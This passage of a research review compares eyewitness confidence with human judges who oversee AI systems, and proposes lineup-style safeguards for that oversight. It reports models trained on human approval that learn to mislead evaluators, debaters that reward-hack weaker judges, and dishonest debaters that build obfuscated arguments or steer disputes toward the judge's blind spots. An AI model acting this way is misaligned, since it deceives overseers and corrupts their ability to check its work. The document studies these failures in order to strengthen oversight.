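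The discussions are the closest test here of whether colleagues can inflate a judge's confidence, as other witnesses' choices inflate an eyewitness's. Confidence rose by about five points in both kinds of discussion, and accuracy hardly changed. But the participants exchanged arguments as well as verdicts. Also, no group answered again without a discussion, so some of the increase might have come from answering the same question a third time.

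Carro and colleagues also checked whether confidence could identify the better judgments. Among people who had read a debate, 61% of judgments were right. Accuracy rose to 74% among judgments made with a confidence of at least 75. Raising the minimum to 85 increased accuracy only to 75% and left just 28% of the judgments. Confidence was therefore useful for deciding which judgments to check first, but a quarter of the surest judgments were still wrong.

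They did not report the same analysis for consultancy. A rating of 85 given after hearing one side may be less reliable than the same rating given after a debate, and a developer who combined both kinds of rating would not know which to trust.

The scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", so these ratings shouldn't be read as probabilities, and a rating of 73 from a group that was right 49% of the time is not strictly a failure of calibration. But the rise from 57 to 73 without any gain in accuracy doesn't depend on how people understood the scale.

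None of these debate experiments used open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to argue for, so none fills the gap that Recchia and colleagues pointed out. Such a consultant would be right more often than one assigned an answer, and people would have better reason to trust it.

### Training a model on people's approval

In the experiments above, nobody trained the model on the judges' verdicts. Such training can change how convincing a model's mistakes are. Wen and colleagues (2024) tested this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on people's judgments.

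The researchers asked people to evaluate a model's outputs before and after this training, on questions about a text and on programming problems. Training made people approve of the outputs more often, but did not necessarily make the outputs more correct. People also became worse at evaluating them:

| Task and training | Evaluation errors before training | Evaluation errors after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
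| Questions, with a reward designed for the task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, with a general-purpose reward | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% |

In the first row, people did worse than chance after training. The most direct finding about confidence comes from the question-answering task, where evaluators marked more wrong answers as correct with 100% confidence after training.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward without the same flaws. When those models were wrong, they misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to come from rewarding an imperfect substitute for correctness, rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

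A developer's test of judges' confidence can therefore go out of date. Judges who are right 90% of the time when they are 90% confident before training may be right much less often at that confidence on the trained model's outputs, because training has favoured whatever persuades them. Eyewitness researchers don't face this problem, since a culprit's face doesn't change in response to earlier witnesses' choices.

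Some later work has looked for training methods that are harder to exploit. Carro and colleagues credit Kenton and colleagues with the first evidence, in 2026, that debate training reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the developer wanted. Carro and colleagues also cite an experiment in which debaters learned to exploit a weaker AI judge, although training improved accuracy on mathematics problems. Both studies used feedback from AI systems, so they don't show whether debate training would stop people from becoming confident in wrong answers.

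### How sure the AI says it is

An AI system can also show a confidence level with its output. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to say which of three cities a photograph showed. Participants made a choice, saw an AI suggestion with a confidence percentage, and then made a final choice. The suggestions were right 70% of the time in all three groups, but the confidence percentages averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third, so the AI's confidence was well calibrated only for the middle group.

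People followed the AI's stated confidence, adopting 70% of the overconfident AI's suggestions, 57% of the well-calibrated one's and 40% of the underconfident one's. The misuse rate, or how often people took wrong advice, was 41% with the overconfident AI and 28% with the well-calibrated one. The AI's help raised accuracy by 12 points when it was well calibrated, but by only about 7 when it was overconfident or underconfident.

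Only 26% of people given the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, less than the 33% expected from guessing among the three possible descriptions.

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with another 126 people, who practised with the AI first. After each practice question, they learned whether the AI had been right, and they were told if it tended to be overconfident or underconfident. About three quarters described the overconfident AI correctly, and they accepted less of its wrong advice. But they also distrusted its suggestions more in general and rejected more of its right ones, so their final accuracy did not improve. New Jersey's instruction to jurors about eyewitness evidence had a similar effect.

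People are not always persuaded by an AI judgment that is stated confidently. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people read accounts of events such as car accidents, some of them partly false. A fictitious lie detector rated each account, and participants then gave their own rating. Participants followed a detector that was right 89% of the time more than one that was right 54% of the time. But the more confident the detector's rating was, the more participants' ratings differed from it, especially when the detector rated an account as a lie.

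This may be partly because people mostly give moderate ratings, which are further from an extreme prediction than from a mild one even if people ignore the prediction. That would not explain why they resisted accusations more. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people normally assume others are honest and are reluctant to accuse anyone of lying. They also found that participants overestimated their own ability to detect lies, which explained part of the resistance.

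The two experiments differ in whether people thought they could judge for themselves. Few people would claim to recognise an unfamiliar city, but many think they can spot a liar. An AI system's stated confidence may therefore influence judges most when they know they lack expertise, which is also when scalable oversight is most needed. Nobody in either experiment judged a long argument, so this is only a hypothesis about debate or consultancy.

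Both teams mainly measured how far people followed the AI, rather than how sure people were of their own final answers. According to Loconte and colleagues, though, earlier research found that an AI system's confidence also affects people's confidence in themselves, and that the effect can last after they stop working with it.

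## Where the comparison with eyewitnesses holds and where it fails

The eyewitness findings will carry over to judges of AI outputs only if confidence works for the same reasons in both groups. The case for trusting a confident witness rests on four premises, and a developer who wants to trust a confident judge needs something like them:

1. The person has an inner signal, such as a feeling of recognition, that varies with the truth.
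2. The signal reaches the person's stated confidence before anything distorts it.
3. Nobody chose the option in front of the person for its power to look right.
4. The authorities control the procedure.

### Whether the judge has anything to go on

A witness's signal comes from having seen the culprit. Even a poor view usually leaves some memory to compare a face with. Exceptions include the few witnesses in Garrett's trial records who said they never saw the culprit's face.

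People judging advanced AI systems may often have no signal of whether an output is correct. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give the example of an evaluator who can read all of an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture but may lack the competence to tell whether it is correct. If that evaluator feels sure, the confidence must come from something other than the mathematics.

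A judge's confidence in a proof might come from the way it is written, which can be a useful guide. AISI notes that people can judge how far to trust an expert from the tone, confidence or crispness of a message, even when they know little about the subject, and asks whether AI models give similar signals. But these cues stop being useful if training rewards a model for sounding like an expert.

A better reply is that judges don't need to know the answer beforehand if the procedure gives them something they can check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, imagine a debate about a large change to a computer program. The critic says that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The AI system that wrote the code defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the critic objects to one step, which relies on a library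 of existing code. The system cites the library's documentation, and the critic answers that the program uses a different version from the one documented. A person can now settle the dispute by looking up the version, without understanding the rest of the program.

This works only if the critic can find the fault. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate with AI judges. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

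### Obfuscated arguments

Sometimes a critic knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano found this problem in 2020, when they ran debates between people on physics questions at OpenAI. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a wrong answer in which neither side could tell which step was false. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. The honest debater could only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct.

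In a simplified example, a quick test has shown that a huge number is not prime. The dishonest debater says that it is prime because it has no factor between 2 and some number X, and none between X and its square root. One of these two claims must be false, because every whole number above 1 that isn't prime has a factor between 2 and its square root. But the honest debater can't say which claim is false without narrowing down where the factor is, and that may take far too long. A judge could perhaps learn to distrust this particular trick, but Barnes and Christiano found nothing that reliably distinguished the dishonest physics arguments from honest ones.

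Obfuscated arguments can also make checking misleading. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and a judge checks 20 of them at random. If only one step is false, the judge has a 2% chance of finding it. A judge who initially thought the argument was 50% likely to be sound, and who finds no mistake, should raise that estimate only to 50.5%. But after confirming 20 steps, the judge may well feel much surer than that, as Recchia and colleagues' participants did when their research found nothing against GPT-4's wrong answers.

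The same 20 checks would be far more informative if unsound arguments always contained many false steps. If one in ten steps of an unsound argument were false, the judge would have an 88% chance of finding at least one of them, and could be 89% sure that an argument was sound after finding none.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues tried to solve the problem by changing the critic's job. In their version of debate, one system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability instead of having to find the false one. The prover must then challenge one probability as too high or too low, and the two debate that claim in the same way. If the prover builds an argument with a flaw that neither side can locate, it can't reliably show that any of the probabilities is wrong, so on average it loses.

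An honest estimator can provably do this with about as much computation as a dishonest prover uses. However, the method rejects some correct arguments, those whose conclusions depend on very small changes in the probabilities. For example, an argument might need 50 claims to all be true. If the estimator gives each claim a probability of 98% instead of 100% and treats them as independent, the probability that all 50 are true falls to 36%.

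Three of the paper's authors found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. The proof is about idealised debaters, and AISI's agenda lists a trial with human participants among the experiments still to be done.

A judge can therefore have a signal as good as a witness's, but only on questions where an honest debater can reduce the dispute to something the judge can check. The judge's confidence alone doesn't show whether this has happened.

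### Remembering and evaluating

A witness's memory of the culprit exists before the police get involved, and what the witness learns later can distort it. Wixted and Wells cite research in which people who merely imagined a childhood event became falsely confident that it had happened. This is why their rule is to trust only a witness's first statement of confidence.

Unlike a witness, a judge receives the evidence during the procedure and starts with only prior beliefs. Carro and colleagues' participants became more accurate after reading a debate, so relying on their first answers would have lost that improvement. The equivalent of a witness's first statement is the confidence a judge reports after considering the evidence but before learning what anyone else thinks of the verdict.

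Double-blind testing protects judges less well than it protects witnesses. It can keep out an officer's encouraging remark because the remark is separate from the witness's memory. In a debate, the debaters use the same sentences to present evidence and to persuade the judge.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how much persuasion can affect judges' verdicts. For each of four detective stories, one AI debater accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments with one of four techniques: making early information dominate, adding logical fallacies, using jargon or making the arguments longer. Each of 369 people read one debate, but not the story, and chose a culprit.

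The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual techniques ranged from about 7 to 11 points, but too few people saw each one to establish that it worked on its own. The longer arguments contained an extra supporting reason, so some of the effect may not have been due to style.

A developer can keep praise and colleagues' opinions away from judges until they have reported their confidence. Shielding them from persuasion is much harder, so the second premise is only partly true for judges.

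### Options chosen because they look right

In 1986 a Virginia court convicted Michael McAlister of a sexual attack that another man had committed. The victim got only a partial view of her attacker when she clawed at his stocking mask, according to Fox News' *Virginia man wrongfully convicted of attempted rape is exonerated*. The sketch made with her help led the police to McAlister, whom they already knew because he had a record of indecent exposure and lived about four miles away. He let detectives photograph him in a plaid shirt like the attacker's, and nobody else in the photo lineup wore one.

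The victim picked Michael McAlister from a lineup that did not include Norman Derr. MAIP, the innocence organisation that helped represent McAlister, says on its page *Michael McAlister* that she mistook him for Derr. McAlister left prison in May 2015 with an absolute pardon from the governor.

The shirt made the lineup unfair, but the sketch would have caused trouble even without the shirt. The sketch came from the victim's own memory, so when she picked McAlister, she was partly repeating the same evidence.

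An innocent suspect may resemble the culprit by chance or because police searched for someone who looked like the culprit. Wixted and Wells think chance resemblance is very rare, and they found no DNA exoneration that it explained. Searching for a likeness makes resemblance much more common, and they expect the problem to grow as police find more suspects through security cameras. People are poor at matching a stranger to a camera image, even a clear one, so the search may lead to an innocent lookalike, whom a witness may then pick with high confidence.

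Training a model on people's approval is also a search for a likeness, in this case to a correct answer. Suppose a judge would confidently approve 2% of a model's wrong answers, hesitantly approve 30% and reject the rest. If the judge sees only the most convincing of *n* independent wrong drafts, the chance of a confident approval is 1 − 0.98ⁿ:

| Wrong drafts to choose from | Confidently approved | Hesitantly approved | Rejected |
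| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 30% | 68% |
| 10 | 18% | 80% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 13% | Under 0.1% |

With strong selection, confident mistakes become more than 40 times as common, while hesitant ones become rarer. Errors therefore concentrate in high-confidence judgments, which a developer would be least likely to recheck. Real training selects less perfectly and also makes right answers more convincing, but the direction of the effect is consistent with the rise in fully confident mistakes that Wen and colleagues found after training.

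The model need not intend to deceive anyone. Lang and Forré recount an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. The hand sometimes only hovered in front of the ball, and from the camera's angle this looked like a grasp. They write the person's feedback as

feedback = sum over all features of (believed amount of the feature × its value to the person)

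The formula for the behaviour's true value is the same, but uses the actual amount instead of the believed amount. Training raises the feedback, which it can do by improving the behaviour or by widening the gap between belief and fact. Lang and Forré suggest modelling what the person believes. If a developer knew that the person thought the hand had grasped the ball, the approval would show that grasping is good, and training could reward real grasps.

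In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one of Google's Gemini models on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker Gemini model, the judge, as the reward. As training went on, the reward kept rising but accuracy began to fall, because the model being trained had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. When they added a critic that argued against each solution, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when a program checked the answers instead of the judge.

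In early trials, the critic won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, until the researchers penalised those over a set limit of at most 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless something restrains the players. They did not test people, so we don't know how fast human judges would become unreliable.

The third premise usually holds for witnesses if the police did not find the suspect through a likeness. It generally fails for models trained on human approval, which is probably the most serious weakness in the comparison.

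### Errors that an opponent can look for

Witnesses make mistakes, but nobody searches for the situations in which they will. The victim in McAlister's case saw little of her attacker because he wore a mask, but he could not make McAlister look like him. A debater trained to win, however, gains from finding the questions that judges get wrong.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. The argument requires a limit on judges' systematic errors but not on their random ones. How low that limit must be is an open question.

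Researchers at AISI have put one such limit in mathematical form. Let μ be a way of drawing questions at random and let ε be a small fraction, such as 1%. They assume that

probability that the judge is wrong about a question drawn from μ ≤ ε

Nobody needs to know which questions the judge gets wrong. To allow for these mistakes, the rules let the debater attacking a claim overrule the judge on any set of questions that makes up no more than ε of μ, and the claim wins only if the argument for it survives. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, a claim can win only when some argument for it can withstand that share of mistaken judgments. The outcome with realistic debaters is less clear.

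A larger ε gives more protection, but it also lets the attacker overrule judgments that a correct argument needs. If an argument depends on a few unusual questions, they may make up so little of μ that the attacker can overrule the judgments on all of them.

The choice of μ matters too. Suppose a judge is right about 99% of a million ordinary questions and wrong about the other 10,000. If trained debaters can steer 30% of their disputes to one of those 10,000, the judge will be wrong in about 31% of debates, while a test on ordinary questions will still show 99% accuracy. The judge may also feel as sure as before. An opponent's ability to find the errors therefore matters more than the judge's average error rate.

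A developer could instead measure the judge's errors on the questions that trained debaters raise, which the transcripts record. Many of these questions have no known answer, but teams of experts could spend longer on a random sample. If the judge were right about all 300 sampled questions, the developer could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%. The sample would go out of date as the debaters learned new tactics.

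Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe average performance, not the worst case. Their debaters argued for assigned statements and did not search for claims that would mislead the judge.

### What developers can do that the police cannot

Some differences make a judge's confidence easier to test and protect than a witness's. A judge can reread a debate, run the code or look up a source, and the material will be the same a year later, whereas a witness can't see the crime again and has to rely on a memory that fades.

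This also makes inflated confidence easier to deal with in oversight. If a developer praises a judge's verdict, the developer can no longer rely on that judgment but can give the same transcript to someone who hasn't heard the praise. Police who have praised a witness's choice can't recover the original memory by running a second lineup.

Developers can run a case twice with one thing changed, whereas police can't repeat a crime in better lighting to see whether the witness would still pick the same man. Liu and colleagues could measure the effect of persuasion because different people judged the same dispute with and without it. Carro and colleagues prepared each debate with the arguments in both orders, so that neither side would benefit overall from speaking first.

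AI debaters can also be questioned in a way that has no equivalent in police work. Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters used an ambiguous word early on and later chose whichever meaning suited them. Their remedy, cross-examination, was to save a copy of the debater when it made a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since then. If its answer differs from the debater's later explanation, the judge can see the contradiction. Experimenters can only approximate this with human debaters, because they can't save a person's state of mind.

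Developers can also mix test items with known answers into a judge's ordinary work to measure directly how accurate the judge's confident verdicts are. For the real lineups in Houston, researchers could only estimate how accurate confident identifications were.

Finally, developers can choose how long judges spend on each case. AISI wants to know whether more time to reflect would help enough to make up for the smaller number of judgments. In theory, people should decide quickly when a question is very easy or so hard that more thought won't help, and spend their time on the cases in between. AISI also asks whether people do this when judging AI outputs.

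Developers therefore control the procedure more fully than the police do, and the fourth premise carries over best. But they can't make judges pay attention. AISI warns that people who audit AI systems for rare failures may see almost only acceptable work, which makes it hard to stay focused, and that they may not know the code they are reviewing. In a debate, the AI systems also largely decide what the judge reads and which questions the verdict depends on.

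## Lineup safeguards applied to AI oversight

Since developers control how judges work, they could borrow the rules that keep a police lineup fair. The oversight versions below are extrapolated mostly from studies of eyewitnesses, forensic examiners and people looking at statistical graphs.

| Safeguard | Version for AI oversight | Error it should prevent | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fillers | Mix in outputs already known to be sound, without saying which they are | False accusations that nobody notices | Extra reading and a supply of suitable outputs |
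| "None of these" | Let the judge say that no output is flawed, or that every answer is wrong | Picking something only because the form demands it | More real flaws go unreported |
| Double-blind testing | Hide which answer the model or the developer favours | Agreeing with the expected answer | The judge loses a hint that is often right |
| Early confidence rating | Ask for it before any discussion or feedback | Confidence inflation | A few seconds per verdict |
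| Full record | Save what the judge saw and the first response to it | Losing or rewriting inconvenient verdicts | Storage and some loss of privacy |

### A lineup of six outputs

Suppose a developer wants human judges to check a model's programs for bugs. Each judge sees six programs and must either pick out a flawed one or say that none is flawed. One program is under test, and the other five are fillers that experts have already found to be sound. The judge doesn't know which is which.

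The six programs should do different jobs. If all six answered the same question, the judge could spot a wrong answer without checking anything, because it would disagree with the other five. The developer would also have little reason to ask, since five sound answers would already settle the question.

Suppose judges review 600 sets, each with five fillers, and accuse a filler in 60 of them. All 60 accusations are false, an average of 12 per filler position. If judges accuse a sound program under test about as often as any one filler, they have also falsely accused the tested program in about 12 sets, or 2% of the 600.

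Researchers used the same arithmetic to estimate how often witnesses in Houston picked innocent suspects. It also works separately for each level of confidence, as these invented figures show:

| Judge's confidence | Accusations of tested programs | Accusations of fillers | Estimated false accusations of tested programs | Estimated share of accusations of tested programs that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
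| High | 50 | 10 | 2 | 96% |
| Low | 40 | 50 | 10 | 75% |
| All | 90 | 60 | 12 | 87% |

The developer gets these estimates without knowing which of the tested programs are flawed, but only under four assumptions:

- The fillers are really sound. If the experts missed a bug, a judge who finds it will appear to have made a mistake.
- Judges can't recognise a filler, for example because they saw it in an earlier set.
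- Few filler accusations come from sets in which the tested program is flawed. Those accusations make the estimate too high, because there was no sound tested program in the set to accuse.
- A sound program under test does not stand out from the fillers.

The estimate is also uncertain because of chance. With 60 filler accusations, its 95% range is about 1.5% to 2.6% of sets. The range would be wider if a few careless judges or a few odd fillers accounted for most of the accusations.

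The design doesn't measure missed flaws, because nobody finds out when the tested program has a bug and the judge says "none". To estimate how often this happens, the developer would need more sets with a known bug in the tested program, like the culprit-present lineups in laboratory studies. Bugs that people plant may be easier to find than the ones a model makes.

### When the tested output stands out

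The last assumption is the most likely to fail. Suppose the fillers come from an older model that writes short programs with few comments, and the tested programs come from a new model that comments every line. Judges may find the unfamiliar style suspicious. They may also work out that the program in the new style is always the one under test, and stop reading the others.

Here is what could happen if judges accuse the tested program in 90 of the 600 sets:

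| How judges treat a sound tested program | Accusations of fillers | Estimated false accusations | Actual false accusations | Estimated share right | Actual share right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like any filler | 60 | 12 | 12 | 87% | 87% |
| With three times as much suspicion | 60 | 12 | 36 | 87% | 60% |
| With as much suspicion, while mostly ignoring the fillers | 5 | 1 | 36 | 99% | 60% |

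The estimate looks best in the bottom row, where the fillers no longer have any effect. Style can also bias judges in the tested program's favor. If judges trust polished programs and the tested program is more polished than the fillers, they will accuse it less often than a filler, whether or not it is sound, and will miss more of its bugs.

Adding more fillers might not help. *The impact of fillers on lineup performance* reports simulations of lineups in which an innocent suspect looked more like the culprit than the fillers did. When the fillers were poor or only fair matches for the culprit, it made no difference whether the lineup had 3, 6 or 12 people, or only the suspect.

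A developer could check for this problem with the equivalent of mock witnesses. People would see the six programs without being told what the programs are supposed to do, and guess which one is under test. By chance, they should be right about 50 times in 300 guesses. If they are right 70 times, the tested programs almost certainly stand out.

Another model could rewrite all six programs in one style, but it might add or remove bugs. Taking the fillers from the model under test would remove most differences in style, but perhaps not in difficulty. Experts can vouch only for programs they can check, and those are probably simpler than the ones the developer most needs help with.

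### Evidence lineups in forensic laboratories

Forensic examiners compare two samples directly, so their work is closer to judging AI outputs than an eyewitness's is. Normally an examiner receives a fingerprint from the crime scene and one from the suspect, and decides whether they match. Wells, Wilford and Smalarz proposed in 2013 that examiners instead compare the crime-scene print with several others, only one of which is the suspect's. They called this the forensic filler-control method, and other researchers call it an evidence lineup.

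They expected three benefits. Examiners would not know which print was the suspect's, so other facts about the case, such as a confession, could not bias them towards it. Matches to fillers would expose mistakes and let laboratories estimate their error rates. Examiners who learned of these mistakes would also become less overconfident.

Miller (1987), in *Procedural Bias in Forensic Science Examinations of Human Hair*, found that 30.4% of conclusions were wrong with the usual procedure and 3.8% with a lineup of hair samples. But none of the suspects' hairs truly matched, so the experiment couldn't show whether lineups make examiners miss real matches.

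The first expected benefit also has support. Quigley-McBride and Wells found in 2018 that fillers neutralised the effect of suggestive case information on novices comparing fingerprints, and *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* replicated the result.

The results with experienced examiners were more mixed. Kukucka and colleagues tested 43 of them in *The impact of evidence lineups on fingerprint expert decisions* (2020). With lineups, the examiners made fewer correct identifications and more often called the evidence inconclusive. Errors were rare, but the lineups occasionally revealed one that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

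The claim that the filler-control method reduces overconfidence fared poorly when researchers tested it. In *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (2025), 347 undergraduates each judged eight fingerprint cases after watching a short training video. Some compared the crime-scene print with the suspect's print alone, while others also saw three fillers and learned of their mistake whenever they matched one.

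| Response | Suspect's print alone | With three fillers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched the suspect's print, correctly | 67.7% | 38.5% |
| Matched the suspect's print, wrongly | 35.7% | 13.2% |
| Said "no match", correctly | 64.3% | 26.7% |
| Said "no match", wrongly | 32.3% | 20.7% |

With a true match in half of the cases, matches to the suspect were right 65% of the time without fillers and 74% with them. Among matches made with more than 90% confidence, accuracy rose from 75% without fillers to 93% with them. But the accuracy of "no match" verdicts fell from 67% to 56% when fillers were added.

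With fillers present, many of the wrong matches that students would otherwise have made to an innocent suspect went to fillers instead. The fillers also made the task harder, and they did not make students better at telling matching prints from non-matching ones.

Students' confidence exceeded their accuracy by 28 percentage points with fillers and by less than one point without. Students who saw fillers were wrong much more often, but the published figures imply that their average confidence in a match was only slightly lower, at roughly 62% compared with 66%. Their calibration did not improve over the eight cases, although they matched a filler in about half of them and learned of the error each time.

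A second experiment with 105 forensic science students had similar results. The instructions for the confidence scale differed slightly between the groups because of a programming error, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Neither experiment let students call the evidence inconclusive, as real examiners can.

These data can also be used to check the arithmetic of the worked design. When no print matched, the undergraduates picked a filler in 60.1% of cases. Dividing by three gives an estimate that they wrongly matched the suspect's print in 20% of cases, but the true figure was 13.2%. For the forensic science students, the estimate would be 17.7% and the true figure was 9.7%. The fillers were apparently more tempting than the innocent suspects' prints. The researchers could see this error because they knew the right answers, but a laboratory using the method on real cases could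 not.

The less reliable "no match" verdicts may matter most for AI oversight. A false match can send an innocent person to prison, but when a judge checks a program, the riskier verdict is often "no flaw", because the developer may then release the program. Fillers known to be sound would make "flaw" verdicts more trustworthy but might make "no flaw" verdicts less so.

A developer who cares mainly about whether approvals are reliable could reverse the lineup. The fillers would be programs with known bugs, and the judge would pick a sound program or say there is none. A judge who approves programs carelessly would then often pick a filler and be caught. Programs with known bugs are also easier to produce than programs known to have none. Nobody appears to have tested this version, and it would probably make the judge's rejections, rather than the approvals, less reliable.

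### Real data among random plots

Statisticians use their own version of the lineup to check whether a pattern in a graph is real. *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009) proposed hiding a plot of the real data among 19 plots of simulated or shuffled data, in which any pattern is accidental. A viewer then picks the plot that looks most different. If the real data contain no real pattern, the viewer has a one in 20 chance of picking their plot, so a correct pick counts as evidence of a pattern at the usual 5% level.

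Several viewers give stronger evidence. If *K* people look at *m* plots and *k* of them pick the real one, chance alone would produce at least that many correct picks with a probability of

P(X ≥ k), where X follows a binomial distribution with K trials and success probability 1/m

With 20 plots, the probability that at least three of five viewers pick the real one by chance is about 0.1%. With six AI outputs, it would be about 3.5% if every judge had to accuse one. The formula assumes that viewers choose independently. Judges who all distrust long programs don't choose independently, so three of their accusations may be little more evidence than one.

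Viewers must not have seen the real plot before, because they might recognise it. Buja and colleagues therefore allow analysts to test themselves only once on the same data. A judge who has already discussed an output would be unsuitable for the same reason.

They also described a second procedure, named after the Rorschach inkblot test, which measures how often a particular person sees patterns that aren't there. Nearly all the plots are random, though the computer may include the real plot with a known probability to keep viewers alert. In the oversight version, a judge would see a set of six sound programs. Any accusation would be false, so the developer could measure the judge's false accusations directly, without guessing how many sets contained a flawed program.

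In the largest test of plot lineups among these studies, viewers missed many of the models' defects. Li, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests*, collected 7,974 judgments from 443 people, who could pick one plot, several or none. The real plots showed the errors left over by a statistical model, and many contained a defect, such as a curve the model had failed to capture. For curves, viewers' choices were strong enough evidence to reject the model in 32% of lineups, while a standard statistical test rejected it in 69%. For errors with an uneven spread, the figures were 56% and 76%.

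Li and colleagues count this in favour of the lineups, because the standard tests reject models for defects too small to matter. That argument doesn't apply well to computer programs, where a single wrong character can matter a great deal. But viewers didn't need to know what kind of defect to look for, whereas each standard test is designed for one kind.

A plot lineup can show that the real plot differs from the others, but not why. In *Colour Blinded by the Noise*, Mason, Rogers and colleagues (2026) point out that colouring the real data differently would make it stand out by design, so a lineup could no longer test whether it differs. A distinctive writing style would cause the same problem in a lineup of AI outputs. Mason and colleagues also note that random noise can produce interesting patterns, and that lineups normally remove all context to keep out viewers' prior beliefs. A judge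 checking a program needs some of that context, because they have to know what the program is supposed to do.

### The option to choose none

According to Clark et al., warning witnesses that the culprit may not be present reduces both correct and false identifications and leaves d′ unchanged, so it only makes witnesses more cautious. Judges who can answer "none" will probably also make fewer false accusations and miss more flaws, though nobody has measured this effect in a lineup of AI outputs.

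A "both are wrong" option matters for training too. When developers ask people to choose the better of two wrong answers, any choice rewards a wrong answer. The option would at least record the problem. "I can't tell" should be a separate option, since the experienced fingerprint examiners called the evidence inconclusive more often when they saw a lineup. If the two were combined, the developer couldn't distinguish a judge who had checked every output from one who had given up.

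Confidence in "none" is also hard to interpret. As *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* explains, an examiner who is 70% sure that nothing matches might be rating the prints in general or only the closest one. Asking judges to rate each output separately would remove the ambiguity.

### Hiding the favoured answer

There is surprisingly little evidence that double-blind lineups make witnesses' choices more accurate. Clark et al. found very few studies comparing them with ordinary lineups, and those had small samples. In one, d′ was slightly lower with a blind administrator, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

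In another experiment, Clark and colleagues trained administrators to steer witnesses subtly towards the suspect. Witnesses picked more innocent suspects, but they also picked more guilty ones, and overall accuracy rose. People are easier to steer towards a face they remember than towards one they don't. Clark et al. point out that if the gain in accuracy justified steering, it would also justify printing a red arrow above the suspect.

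An arrow pointing to the suspect in a lineup would defeat the purpose of asking the witness, because the police already know whom they suspect. Similarly, Recchia and colleagues' participants would have scored slightly higher by always agreeing with GPT-4, but a developer would then have learned nothing from their verdicts that wasn't already in GPT-4's answers.

How much a developer can hide from a judge depends on the task. Someone checking a program has to know what it should do, but not which model wrote it or that the model reported no errors. In a debate, the judge has to hear both claims, but does not need to know which one the developer believes.

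In consultancy the judge has to know what the AI system is arguing for, so fillers can't hide this. The judge can still record an estimate before reading the argument, as Recchia and colleagues' participants did, so that the developer can see how much the argument changed it. Whole sessions on questions with known answers could serve as fillers if judges can't tell these questions from the others.

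### Recording the first judgment

Asking judges for their confidence before any discussion takes little effort, and the experiments on feedback to witnesses are a good reason to do it. But other things the judge has seen can still affect the rating. *Legal System v. Eyewitness* (Colloff, Wilson and Flowe, 2021) describes an experiment in which people rated six faces one after another, from −100 (certainly not the culprit) to +100 (certainly the culprit). After picking a face, they became surer that later faces were not the culprit.

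Judges who know that a set contains at most one flawed program may similarly check the rest less carefully once they have accused one. Randomising the order of the programs would stop this from always favouring the same position, and recording the order would let the developer measure the effect.

After saving judges' confidence ratings, a developer could tell them about their mistakes on fillers, where the truth is known. This feedback might reduce their overconfidence. In a 1987 experiment by Arkes and colleagues, people who learned the correct answers to the first five of 35 general knowledge questions were less overconfident on the other 30. But the fingerprint students did not improve in this way, so feedback can't be relied on to help.

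A full record would include every output in the set, their order, the verdict, the confidence rating, the time taken and the reason given. It should also include "none" verdicts and any repeated attempts. Otherwise a developer could ask several judges and keep only the most convenient answer.

The reason is useful because it lets another person check the accusation. Buja and colleagues' viewers are allowed to say just that a plot feels different, but a judge who says a program has a bug should have to point to the line, so that someone can run the code and test the claim.

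Evidence is mixed on whether a fuller record of an eyewitness identification improves later decisions. Clark et al. describe two experiments in which mock jurors watched a video of the identification. The video made jurors better at telling correct witnesses from mistaken ones in only one of them.

### Showing outputs together or one at a time

Researchers long disagreed about whether witnesses should see all the faces together, in a simultaneous lineup, or one by one, in a sequential lineup. Supporters of sequential lineups feared that witnesses who saw the faces together would compare them and pick whoever looked most like the culprit, even if the culprit was absent. In a sequential lineup, the witness has to compare each face with memory and say yes or no before seeing the next.

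Sequential lineups reduce false identifications, but they also reduce correct ones. Clark et al., who oppose the change to sequential lineups, found that sequential and simultaneous lineups gave equal d′ in studies published before 2012. In later studies that used ROC curves, the sequential format was no better and sometimes worse. They think the older preference for it came from measuring accuracy with a ratio that rises when witnesses are more cautious.

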